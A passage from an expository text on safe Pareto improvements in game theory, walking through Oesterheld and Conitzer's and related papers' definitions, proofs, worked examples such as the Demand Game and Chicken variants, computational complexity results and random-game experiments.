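If both countries send an army to claim the desert, they fight a war and each loses 3. An armed country that meets an unarmed one invades it. Either armed action therefore gives a higher payoff than either unarmed action, whatever the other country does, so both representatives will arm. The remaining game is a version of Chicken, in which each side wants to demand the desert if the other will refrain.

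The countries can remove the risk of war without deciding who gets the desert. Each gives its representative two instructions:

- Choose only between the two unarmed actions.
- If both sides demand the desert unarmed, treat that deadlock as being as bad as war, at −3 each, although it is really worth 1 to each country.

The representatives then play this game:

| Instructed game | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
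|---|---|---|
| Demand, unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in the armed part of the original game, so a representative should demand the desert without an army if they would have demanded it with one, and refrain otherwise. The next table compares the countries' real payoffs in each case.

| Who demands the desert | Default, armed | New instructions, unarmed |
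|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The instructions change the payoffs only where there would have been a war, and there each country gains 4.

Each representative is told to treat a harmless deadlock as if it were war, which keeps both as cautious as they were before. A representative who knew the real payoffs would always demand the desert, since demanding unarmed gives its country 1 instead of 0 against a demand and 2 instead of 1 against a country that refrains. Both sides would then demand, and each country would get 1. This is not an SPI, because by default Bobbesia's representative might have backed down, which would have given Aliceland 2.

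Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other country giving the same ones. A country that disarmed alone would get −5.

### Doing without probabilities

If the countries knew how their representatives would play, they could find a simpler solution. In the symmetric equilibrium of the armed game, each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4. War breaks out one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Both countries could do better by telling their representatives to arm and refrain, which guarantees each country a payoff of 1.

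Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the players can't or won't make such a forecast. People often delegate a decision because they can't evaluate it themselves. Game theory also has no accepted method for predicting which of several equilibria will occur. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls this problem probably unsolvable. The symmetric equilibrium is a natural guess here only because the two countries are in the same position.

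The countries may also make different forecasts. Suppose Aliceland thinks that, by default, it has a 90% chance of getting the desert and a 10% chance of war. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so it will reject a settlement that gives it 1. Bobbesia may be just as confident that it will get the desert. Honest discussion might correct these forecasts, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* points out that players may hide their true beliefs as a bargaining tactic.

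An SPI avoids this dispute because each country can compare the default with the new instructions one row at a time. Aliceland is no worse off in any row, so it doesn't need to know how likely each row is. This is the dominance principle from decision theory: choose an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

### The formal definition

Write G for the original game and G′ for the game that the new instructions tell the representatives to play. G′ can leave out some of the players' actions and change the payoffs that the representatives pursue. Π(G) is the outcome that the representatives reach when they play G, and uᵢ is player i's real payoff. G′ is an SPI on G if

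uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if, in addition, at least one player has uᵢ(Π(G′)) > uᵢ(Π(G)) with positive probability. The new instructions in the Demand Game are therefore a strict SPI if there is any chance of war by default. (Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition of a strict SPI has a misprint, with G′ on both sides of the last inequality. No game could satisfy that, and a parallel definition later in the journal version has the right comparison.)

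The "with certainty" condition is demanding because it compares what happens with what would have happened by default. Suppose each representative decides by rolling a die. If they roll again under the new instructions, Aliceland might get 0 when it would have got 2 by default. The table's row-by-row comparison holds only if the same rolls would have decided both games. With new rolls, the countries still gain on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, each row is as likely as before, so each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

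Other papers define the term slightly differently. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) counts a change as an SPI only if it strictly improves at least one possible outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) drops the requirement that the representatives play a modified game. It defines an SPI as any transformation of the players' programs that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever the original programs were.

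### Two assumptions about the representatives

Nobody can observe both Π(G) and Π(G′), since the representatives play only one of the two games. To prove that G′ is an SPI, the players need some assumption about how play in one game relates to play in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two:

- **Elimination.** An action is strictly dominated if another action pays its player more whatever the others do. Representatives never choose such an action, and removing it from the game does not change what they choose.
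- **Isomorphism.** Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions, and rescaling each player's payoffs by a positive factor and a constant, turns one into the other. If neither game has a strictly dominated action, the representatives play the two games in corresponding ways.

Elimination is plausible only if the representatives play once and can't make commitments of their own, though game theorists have rarely questioned it. Defection is strictly dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but representatives who played repeatedly or read each other's code might well cooperate.

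Two games can match in more than one way. Rock, paper, scissors, for example, matches itself if rock becomes paper, paper becomes scissors and scissors becomes rock. If the isomorphism assumption required representatives to respect every match, a representative who plays rock would also have to play paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that the representatives follow one of the matches. They prove that if one match leaves every player at least as well off, all the others do too, so the players don't need to know which one the representatives follow.

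They also show that the two assumptions are compatible. Suppose each representative has a book with one page for every type of game that has no strictly dominated actions. Isomorphic games share a page, and each page lists one action. To play a game, the representative removes the strictly dominated actions, finds the page for the game that remains and plays the action corresponding to the one listed. Such a representative satisfies both assumptions. Alice's book may differ from Bob's, so their choices can still lead to war. The assumptions therefore don't require the representatives to coordinate or even to play an equilibrium.

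### The proof

An outcome correspondence Φ from a game G to a game H lists, for each outcome of G, the outcomes that might occur in H if the representatives would have reached that outcome in G. Oesterheld and Conitzer write G ~Φ H when Π(H) is certain to be on the list Φ(Π(G)). If the list for some outcome is empty, the representatives never reach that outcome in G. Following a correspondence from G to H and then one from H to K gives a correspondence from G to K.

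A correspondence is Pareto-improving if every outcome on the list for a gives every player at least as much as a does. Theorem 3 in the journal version states that G′ is an SPI on G if and only if there is a Pareto-improving outcome correspondence from G to G′. The proof has two short parts:

1. Suppose there is such a correspondence Φ, and let a be the outcome that the representatives would reach in G. In G′ they reach some outcome on the list Φ(a). Every outcome on that list gives every player at least as much as a. This is true whatever a is, so G′ is an SPI.
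2. Suppose instead that G′ is an SPI. For each outcome a of G, let Φ(a) list every outcome of G′ that gives every player at least as much as a. By the definition of an SPI, the outcome of G′ is certain to be on the list for the outcome of G. So Φ is an outcome correspondence, and it is Pareto-improving by construction.

For the Demand Game, the correspondence takes two steps. First, the armed actions strictly dominate the unarmed ones, so by the elimination assumption the representatives play the game with only the armed actions exactly as they would play the original. Second, this armed game is isomorphic to the instructed game, with "demand, armed" matching "demand, unarmed" and "refrain, armed" matching "refrain, unarmed". Neither game has a strictly dominated action, so the representatives play them in corresponding ways. Together, the two steps give a correspondence from the original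 game to the instructed game. It turns war into deadlock, which raises each country's real payoff from −3 to 1, and leaves the real payoffs of the other three outcomes unchanged. The correspondence is therefore Pareto-improving, and by Theorem 3 the instructed game is an SPI.

Proving an SPI in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires only the elimination assumption. Both representatives are certain to defect by default, so an agreement that leaves them only the option of cooperating is an SPI. With the payoffs used earlier, it raises each player's payoff from 1/4 to 3/4.

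### When labels, history or framing matter

In the Demand Game, the guarantee depends heavily on the isomorphism assumption. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise the objection that people sometimes coordinate on what Thomas Schelling called focal points, options that stand out because of their names or context rather than their payoffs. They reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, so two games with the same payoffs but different contexts would not count as equivalent unless the context could be translated too. In the rest of the paper, they assume that no such context affects the representatives' decisions.

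This reply keeps the theorem correct but leaves the players to check whether it applies to them. The Demand Game shows how it could fail to apply. Suppose Alice, who leads Aliceland's commission, would never order an invasion but would willingly send a politician to claim the desert, while Bob would demand the desert either way. By default, Aliceland gets 0 and Bobbesia gets 2. Under the new instructions, both sides demand the desert and each gets 1, so the change leaves Bobbesia worse off.

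History could have the same effect. If Aliceland has always backed down in armed standoffs, both representatives may expect it to do so again. They may have no such precedent for unarmed disputes, and might settle this one in Aliceland's favor. Bobbesia would then get 0 instead of 2.

A representative might also refuse to treat deadlock as a disaster. If Alice cares more about Aliceland than about her instructions, she knows that deadlock is really worth 1 to her country, so she will always demand the desert. Bobbesia again loses if Alice would have backed down in an armed dispute.

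The assumption is easier to defend for a program that sees only the payoffs and follows a fixed procedure like the one with the book. A person or a language model that reads a description of the game may also respond to the wording.

A weaker assumption might be easier to believe, but we may be able to prove less with it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider two versions of the Stag Hunt, the second of which has higher payoffs for the cooperative action or lower payoffs for the cautious one.

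| First version | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Play safe | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

| Second version | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| Play safe | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

They suggest that anyone who would cooperate in the first version would also cooperate in the second. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't make the second version an SPI. If both representatives would have played safe in the first version, it might be that only one of them switches to cooperating in the second. The row player could then get 1 instead of 7.

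### A change that one player can make alone

Both countries have to change their instructions in the Demand Game. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one player has to restrict its representative's actions or change the payoffs the representative pursues. Their example is the Complicated Temptation Game, in which two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. Robot 2 manages a resource that both robots need and can control access tightly or allow free access. Robot 1 can try to steal the resource or refrain. The table uses the payoffs from the 2021 draft, in which the owner of Robot 1 prefers project 2 and the owner of Robot 2 prefers project 1.

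| Robot 1 / Robot 2 | Control, project 1 | Control, project 2 | Free access, project 1 | Free access, project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal, project 1 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Steal, project 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Refrain, project 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| Refrain, project 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Stealing is better for Robot 1's owner than refraining, whatever Robot 2 does, so Robot 1 steals. Robot 2 responds by controlling access, which makes both robots less efficient. The robots' choice of projects is uncertain because their owners prefer different ones.

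The owner of Robot 1 can improve this situation alone by committing the robot not to steal. Robot 2 then does better by allowing free access. To keep the choice of projects unchanged, the owner also tells Robot 1 to value each combination of projects as it would have under stealing and tight control: 2 if both robots choose project 1, 4 if both choose project 2, and 1 otherwise. The payoffs to Robot 2's owner are all 1 higher than before, which makes no difference under the isomorphism assumption. The robots should therefore choose the same projects as they would by default.

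| Projects chosen by Robot 1 and Robot 2 | Default payoffs | Real payoffs after the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both owners gain in every row. If the owner of Robot 1 left its payoffs at their real values, the remaining game would no longer be isomorphic to the default one. The owner of Robot 2 might then worry that project 2 had become more likely.

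One objection is that a player who alone can make commitments has no reason to avoid harming the other player. Robot 1's owner could commit it to refrain and work on project 2. Robot 2's best response would be to allow free access and join project 2, which gives Robot 1's owner 5 and Robot 2's owner 3. But if the robots would have worked on project 1 by default, this commitment lowers the payoff of Robot 2's owner from 4 to 3.

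Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that dictating terms makes sense in many cases, but reply that the other player might retaliate instead of giving in. Robot 2 could respond with tight control, which would leave both owners with 0, instead of 5 for Robot 1's owner and 3 for Robot 2's. The other player may have committed to such a response in advance, may want a reputation for resisting coercion, or may simply be angry. In experiments with the ultimatum game, people often split the money equally, although a purely selfish responder would accept even a tiny share. An SPI gives the other player no such reason to retaliate, because it leaves them at least as well off as before. The reply is therefore strongest when the player making the commitment has reason to fear retaliation, and weak when the opponent will certainly give in.

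### What happens if the other side refuses

Bobbesia might agree to disarm and then send an army anyway. The countries can prevent this with programs that read each other's code, as in the program equilibria of the previous section. By Theorem 1 in the journal version, the players can carry out any SPI in a program equilibrium, provided that default play gives each player at least their minimax payoff on average. The minimax payoff is the same as the individually rational payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem, and with two players it equals the maximin value v.

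The proof uses a matching program with the same punishment as in Tennenholtz's proof, except that programs that match tell their representatives to play the SPI. For each player in a two-player game,

payoff from refusing ≤ v ≤ average default payoff ≤ average payoff under the SPI,

so nobody gains by refusing. The middle inequality is the theorem's condition, and it links the SPI to the payoff floor. If the default is very bad, a player might do better by refusing the SPI and taking the floor.

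In the Demand Game, v is 0. A country can guarantee itself at least 0 by arming and refraining, and its opponent can keep it from getting more by arming and demanding. The condition fails if the representatives would always go to war, since each country would then get −3. The SPI is still a program equilibrium in that case, because every unarmed outcome gives each country at least 0. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

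The floor holds only if both players submit the matching program. In the Demand Game, if Bobbesia doesn't submit it, Aliceland's punishment is to arm and demand the desert. If Bobbesia arms but refrains from demanding the desert, Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0. If Bobbesia also demands the desert, there is a war and Aliceland gets −3, which is 3 less than it could have guaranteed and possibly less than it would have got by default.

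Aliceland could protect itself by arming and refraining whenever the programs differ. But Bobbesia could then refuse, demand the desert with an army and get 2, the most it could get under the SPI. As in Chicken, protecting the floor conflicts with deterrence.

A milder response to refusal is to tell the representative to play the original game. If default play is an equilibrium, this makes the SPI an equilibrium too. A player who refuses then faces the other side's default policy and can't get more than the default payoff against it, while the SPI gives them at least that much. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not assume that the representatives play an equilibrium, so their proof relies on the threat of punishment. They also mention an alternative to separate programs, a joint contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed it.

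### How hard it is to find one

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has a nontrivial SPI of this kind is NP-complete, even with only two players. A computer can therefore check a proposed SPI quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every game. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Removing dominated actions is easy. It is harder to match each remaining action with an action of the original game so that every outcome becomes at least as good for everyone. In the Demand Game, each country can match its two armed actions with two of the four original actions in 12 ways, so there are 144 combinations to check. If each player had 20 actions and 10 of them survived elimination, there would be more than 10²³ combinations. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no fast method works in general unless P = NP, by showing that such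 a method could also solve a known hard problem, finding a copy of one network inside another.

The difficulty of the search depends mainly on how many actions survive elimination. If the original game has m actions in total and l survive, the search takes time at most roughly proportional to mˡ. When four actions survive, doubling m multiplies this limit by 16. A computer can therefore search a large game if most of its actions are strictly dominated.

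Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) found that the problem is also much easier when the players start with a list of candidate games. Under the elimination and isomorphism assumptions, a computer can combine correspondences, as in the proof for the Demand Game, to quickly determine which games on the list are SPIs on which others. They proved that this method finds every SPI on the list that the assumptions imply. If players instead make arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond, checking even a single candidate can be hard.

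Negotiators with a few proposals in mind can test them easily if they can write down the payoffs. Searching for the best proposal in a large game may be impractical, and the game may have no SPI. The Demand Game has one only because the countries have unarmed actions that can stand in for the armed ones. Where a game has no such actions, the players may be able to create them with a token game, whose moves are announcements that the players have agreed to act on.

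## Which games allow a safe Pareto improvement, and with what commitments?

The agreement that Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed for the Demand Game requires each representative to treat a harmless deadlock as if it were war, and it is hard to check whether they do. If both representatives demand the desert unarmed, Bobbesia can't tell whether Aliceland's representative followed the instruction and took a gamble, or ignored it because deadlock does no harm. To find out, Bobbesia would have to see how the representative makes decisions. That may be possible if the representative is a program, but not if it is a person or a committee with a stake in the outcome.

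*Promises Made, Promises Kept* replaces such instructions with promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Courts or the fear of losing one's reputation can enforce these promises. The players don't need representatives, because they can play the changed game themselves. The proofs still rely mainly on the elimination and isomorphism assumptions.

### Promises that others can check

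The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can put loopholes in the fine print. Bob can limit the damage by insisting on a simple contract, but simple contracts are less flexible. Loopholes benefit Alice whatever Bob does, so by default she uses them and he insists on a simple contract. If she promises their friends to leave out the loopholes, Bob can accept a complicated contract. Each player's payoff is then 1 higher than before for every combination of demands.

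The printed payoffs don't quite support this conclusion. Once the loopholes are gone, Bob gets the same payoff from a simple contract as from a complicated one, so the elimination assumption doesn't rule out the simple one. If he still insisted on a simple contract, Alice would get 1 less than by default and Bob 1 more. The example works if Bob does even slightly better with a complicated contract than with a simple one.

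For a token game, the players must instead promise to do what they agreed beforehand for each combination of announcements. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole passage or only the disputed part, either by announcement or by sending its navy. Claiming the whole passage is strictly dominated, so by default both countries claim only the disputed part and play a version of Chicken.

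| Default game | Announcement | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country is confident of getting 5, they can't agree on a fixed settlement, because no outcome or lottery gives both of them more than 3.5. But they can agree to each write "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper, turn the papers over together and act on the result. This agreement changes every payoff v to 0.6v + 2.

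| Token game | "Announcement" | "Navy" |
|---|---|---|
| "Announcement" | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| "Navy" | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

The countries produce these payoffs using outcomes they would never reach by default. When both claim the whole passage, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the payoffs are 8 and −1. If only one country writes "navy", a lottery gives it the 8 with probability 2/3 and the −1 with probability 1/3, for an average of 5 for that country and 2 for the other. If both write "navy", they fight over the disputed part with probability 1/2 and otherwise settle for 2 each, for an average of −4. A coin toss that both can see decides each lottery, so each country can tell whether the other has kept its promise.

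The token game is isomorphic to the default game, and none of its payoffs are lower, so it is an SPI. But its payoffs are averages over the lotteries, so a country that would have got 5 for certain by default may end up with −1. To avoid this, the players can use a token game without lotteries, in which each combination of announcements leads to one definite outcome of the original game.

Players can make a third kind of promise if they can prove what they would have done by default. For example, everyone might know that a player always copies a certain public figure. In the Complicated Temptation Game, the owner of Robot 1 could promise that the robot will not steal and will work on whichever project it would have chosen by default. The owner then doesn't need to change the robot's preferences. If all players can reveal their defaults, they only have to agree on a replacement for each outcome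 they want to avoid. They don't need the isomorphism assumption, because nobody has to predict how a new game will be played.

The type of promise determines how hard it is to decide whether an SPI exists. "Polynomial time" in the table means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size.

| Promise | Deciding whether an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| Disarmament, by one player or several | NP-complete |
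| Token game with lotteries | Polynomial time |
| Token game without lotteries | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players |
| Acting on one player's revealed default | NP-hard |
| Acting on all players' revealed defaults | Polynomial time |

The hard problems require finding a part of the original game with the right structure, much as in the search for new instructions. Even checking a single proposed disarmament is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Nobody knows how to solve that problem in polynomial time, although most researchers think it is easier than the NP-complete problems. The difficulty remains even if one player gives up just one action, because this can move play to an entirely different part of the game.

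Token games are easier because the players design the new game themselves. They only need to find a suitable rescaling of each player's payoffs, which can be done quickly with linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. If all players can reveal their defaults, an SPI exists whenever at least one possible default outcome has a Pareto improvement.

### Adding payments to a token game

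*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players pay each other, destroy some of their own payoff, or trade with an outsider. Its first example is Chicken with Concede, in which Player 2, who chooses the column, has one more action than in ordinary Chicken.

| Chicken with Concede | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
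| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 gets 0 by conceding, and 1 or 3 by swerving, so conceding is strictly dominated. By default, the players therefore play ordinary Chicken and never reach the outcomes with the highest total payoff, 8. They can use those outcomes in a token game that changes each payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5.

| Announcements | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
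|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, both swerve with probability 7/12 |
| Only Player 1 "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Only Player 2 "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays 4 |

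For example, if only Player 1 announces "dare", the players first get 8 and 0, and the payment of 3 turns this into 5 and 3. No payoff is lower than by default, so the token game is an SPI.

Under the lottery, the players still collide in 5 out of 12 cases when both announce "dare", which keeps them as cautious as they were by default. The instruction to treat deadlock as war in the Demand Game has the same purpose.

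Other rescalings would also be SPIs. For example, adding 1 to every payoff works because the payments can then give 6 and 2 when one player announces "dare". It would do more for a player who wins the standoff and less for two players who collide.

### Why one good outcome can block an improvement

Without payments, the players can improve Chicken with Concede much less, because a token game must rescale all of a player's payoffs by the same rule, v → mv + b, with m > 0.

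Consider the outcome in which only Player 2 dares, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 1 and Player 2 a payoff of 5. This outcome is Pareto optimal: no other outcome or lottery gives either player more without giving the other less. An SPI can't lower anyone's payoff, so it must leave both of these payoffs unchanged. For Player 1, the rule must therefore turn 1 into 1, which means that

new payoff = 1 + m(v − 1).

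Player 1 also has default payoffs of 3, 5 and −9. If m is less than 1, the 3 and the 5 become smaller, and if m is greater than 1, the −9 becomes lower. So m must be 1, and none of Player 1's payoffs can change.

Player 2 has more room for improvement. The fixed payoff of 5 is Player 2's highest, so all the others can rise toward it. For example, the rule v → 0.75v + 1.25 leaves 5 unchanged and raises 3 to 3.5, 1 to 2 and −9 to −5.5.

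When both players announce "dare", Player 1 must still get −9, but Player 2 must now get −5.5. No outcome of the game gives these payoffs, because the only one that gives Player 1 as little as −9 is a real collision, which also gives Player 2 −9. The players can still reach them if they can commit to destroying part of their own payoffs, which economists call money burning. They both swerve, which gives them 3 each, and then Player 1 burns 12 and Player 2 burns 8.5.

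Money burning therefore makes an SPI possible here, but only Player 2 gains from it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this is true of every two-player game in which an ordinary token game offers no SPI. They also prove that two players can find an isomorphic SPI with money burning in exactly two cases:

- No possible default outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Exactly one pair of default payoffs is Pareto optimal, and it contains the highest default payoff of a player who has at least one other default payoff.

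If two different pairs are Pareto optimal, each player has two payoffs that can't change. Only the rule with m = 1 and b = 0 leaves two different numbers unchanged, so no SPI of this kind exists. Ordinary Chicken is an example, because each player's victory is Pareto optimal.

Payments relax the constraint, because players who can pay each other can share any increase in the total. An outcome then blocks an improvement only if its total payoff is the highest in the game. In Chicken with Concede, the outcome with payoffs of 1 and 5 has a total of 6, less than the 8 the players could get if Player 2 conceded, so all payoffs can change. In general, an SPI with payments exists if no possible default outcome reaches the highest total. If some do, an SPI exists only if one player gets the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest across the possible default outcomes,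 and the player gets a different payoff in at least one other default outcome.

Payments can make an SPI possible even when the game has no dominated actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Asymmetric Chicken is the same as the game above, except that there is no option to concede and Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone. That outcome has the highest total payoff, 7, and 6 is Player 1's highest payoff, so Player 1's other payoffs can be raised toward 6. The best SPI replaces each of Player 1's payoffs v with 0.8v + 1.2, which leaves 6 unchanged and raises −9 to −6, 1 to 2 and 3 to 3.6. Player 2's payoffs stay the same.

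If Player 1 instead gets 5 for daring alone, as Player 2 does, no SPI with payments exists. In this Symmetric Chicken, the two payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the collision. There is no SPI because neither player's payoff is the same across those outcomes, but is 5, 3 or 1 depending on the outcome.

Linear programming can find the best SPI with money burning or payments in polynomial time, for any number of players. However, the model with payments assumes that players can transfer any amount of payoff without loss. Companies may come close to this when the dispute is about money. Two countries at risk of war would find it harder to compensate each other for lost lives, and the loser may be unable to pay.

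### Selling the risk of a collision

In Symmetric Chicken, the players can still gain if they involve someone else. They agree to avoid real collisions but to pay an outsider if both announce "dare". They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the price. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the buyer an outside bettor and the right to the payment a security. The scheme works as follows:

1. The players create a security that pays 24 if both announce "dare" and nothing otherwise. The 24 is the difference between the highest total payoff, 6, and the total after a collision, −18.
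2. They sell the security, split the proceeds equally and play the token game.
3. If both announce "dare", they really both swerve and get 3 each. Each then pays the bettor 12, which leaves them with −9 each, as after a collision.
4. After any other announcements, they act as announced and get their default payoffs.

Apart from the proceeds, each player gets exactly what they would have got by default, so the scheme is a safe Pareto improvement if the bettor pays anything.

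The price depends on the probability the bettor assigns to both players announcing "dare". In the mixed equilibrium of Symmetric Chicken, each player dares with probability 1/6, so both dare with probability 1/36. The security is then worth 24/36, or 2/3. By default, the players' expected total payoff is 6 − 2/3 = 16/3. If a bettor pays the full 2/3, the expected total rises to 6, the highest possible in the game, and each player gains 1/3.

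The scheme works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed amount at the start and pay out when things go badly. Only the bettor needs to estimate how likely a collision is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this is reasonable because an outsider has no reason to misstate the probabilities as a bargaining tactic.

Selling the security must not change how the players play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld make three assumptions. First, the players make no other commitments before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by committing to dare. Second, the bettor, who profits if both players announce "dare", can't influence them. Third, the price doesn't affect what the players believe about each other. A third party could ensure this last condition by holding the money and keeping the price secret until the game is over.

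Under these assumptions, the scheme works in nearly every game. It fails only if all possible default outcomes have the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher total. This result requires a bettor who thinks every outcome that survives elimination has some chance of occurring, and who will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. If nobody wants to estimate the probabilities, two groups of players in separate games can exchange their securities instead. Each group then receives a payment whenever the other group's game goes badly.

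### How often random games allow an improvement

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently and at random between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they computed whether an SPI exists and how much the best one raises the players' total payoff. They treated all default outcomes that survive elimination as equally likely.

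The table combines all seven sizes. A "fixed agreement" is a single outcome or lottery that is at least as good for both players as every possible default outcome. "New instructions" is Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method. The third column is the average gain over all games, with games that have no SPI counted as zero, and the last column is the average over only the games that have one.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain, all games | Average gain, games with an SPI |
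|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0.58 |
| Fixed agreement with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| New instructions | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| New instructions with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0.44 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 0.51 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 0.46 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 0.33 |

Token games with payments offer an SPI far more often than any other method, but in 71% of the games where they do, the SPI benefits only one player. Ordinary token games add little, because in about five-sixths of the games where they offer an SPI, the players could have used a fixed agreement instead.

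The results also depend on which actions the players can rule out. If players also ignore actions that a random mix of other actions strictly dominates, the success rate rises from 9.0% to 13.5% for ordinary token games and from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution gave a similar pattern.

These percentages are useful for comparing the methods, but they are weak evidence of how often real conflicts allow an SPI, because real conflicts have a structure that random payoffs lack. In the Demand Game, the armed and unarmed actions can stand in for each other because they are two versions of the same dispute. Independent random payoffs rarely produce such a match. If real disputes often have a less destructive version, such as a court case instead of a fight, the experiments may underestimate how often new instructions or disarmament would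 help.

Random games may overstate how often payments can produce an SPI, because random payoffs almost never give two outcomes exactly the same total, while disputes over how to divide something often do. If two companies argue over a contract worth a fixed sum, every peaceful division has the same total, so payments between them can't produce an SPI, as in Symmetric Chicken. If the totals differ only slightly, payments don't help much. For example, if Player 1 got 5.01 instead of 5 for daring alone in Symmetric Chicken, an SPI would exist, but it would raise Player 1's payoff after a collision by only about 0.035.

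In larger random games, fewer actions are strictly dominated, so methods that rely on eliminated actions have fewer of them to use. The experiments stop at nine actions per player, while negotiators may have thousands of possible offers. The experiments also used both players' exact payoffs, but negotiators usually have to estimate the other side's. An agreement based on wrong estimates may not preserve the structure of the real game.

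### Comparing games that others will play

The methods above search for a better version of a given game. In their 2025 paper on choosing games, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider someone who chooses which of several games other people will play, such as a friend of the players or the designer of an auction. The designer may care about profit rather than the players' payoffs, so the paper uses the broader term "safe improvement" for a game whose outcome is certain to be at least as good by the chooser's standard.

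Some games can't be compared without predicting how people would play them. Suppose a friend can let Alice and Bob play either Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. If $5 is more than they would get from some outcomes of Chicken and less than from others, the better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. Related games are easier to compare. If one game is Chicken with an extra dominated action and the other is Chicken with every payoff x changed to 2x + 4, the elimination and isomorphism assumptions link their outcomes one by one.

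To refute a claimed safe improvement, it is enough to find one way of playing all the games that fits every assumption and makes the supposedly better game worse. Proving the claim requires showing that no such way of playing exists. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with many games and many assumptions linking them, deciding whether such a claim is true is co-NP-complete, which means that no fast general method exists unless P = NP. This remains true even if every game is small and the chooser judges outcomes by whether they are Pareto improvements.

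The hard cases in the proof involve games with several equilibria, where the players always coordinate on one of them. Context such as labels or history links the players' choices across games. Suppose that each game has a red, a green and a blue equilibrium, and that in certain pairs of games the players never choose the same color. Working out what these restrictions imply is like coloring a network with three colors so that no neighbors match, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

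The puzzle becomes easy if one can rank the outcomes within each game so that the assumptions satisfy a condition called max-closedness. Under this condition, if an assumption allows outcome a in one game to go with outcome b in another, and c in the first game to go with d in the second, it must also allow the higher-ranked of a and c to go with the higher-ranked of b and d. The ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences. No ranking works for the color assumption. The elimination and isomorphism assumptions always satisfy the condition, so a computer can quickly find every SPI they imply on a list of candidate games. This remains true if one adds the assumption that players choose a pure equilibrium where one exists, or the assumption about the two versions of the Stag Hunt.

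The list of possible games can also be infinite, for example when players can give their representatives any payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a safe improvement follows from infinitely many games and assumptions, it follows from a finite number of them.

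## Would a self-interested player agree to one, and to which?

An SPI leaves every player at least as well off as under the default, whatever the default would have been. A player might still refuse one, because the guarantee assumes that everyone bargains as they would have without the SPI, and agreeing to it might change how the others bargain. In Chicken, for example, a driver who would have won by going straight is worse off if better bumpers encourage the other driver to go straight too.

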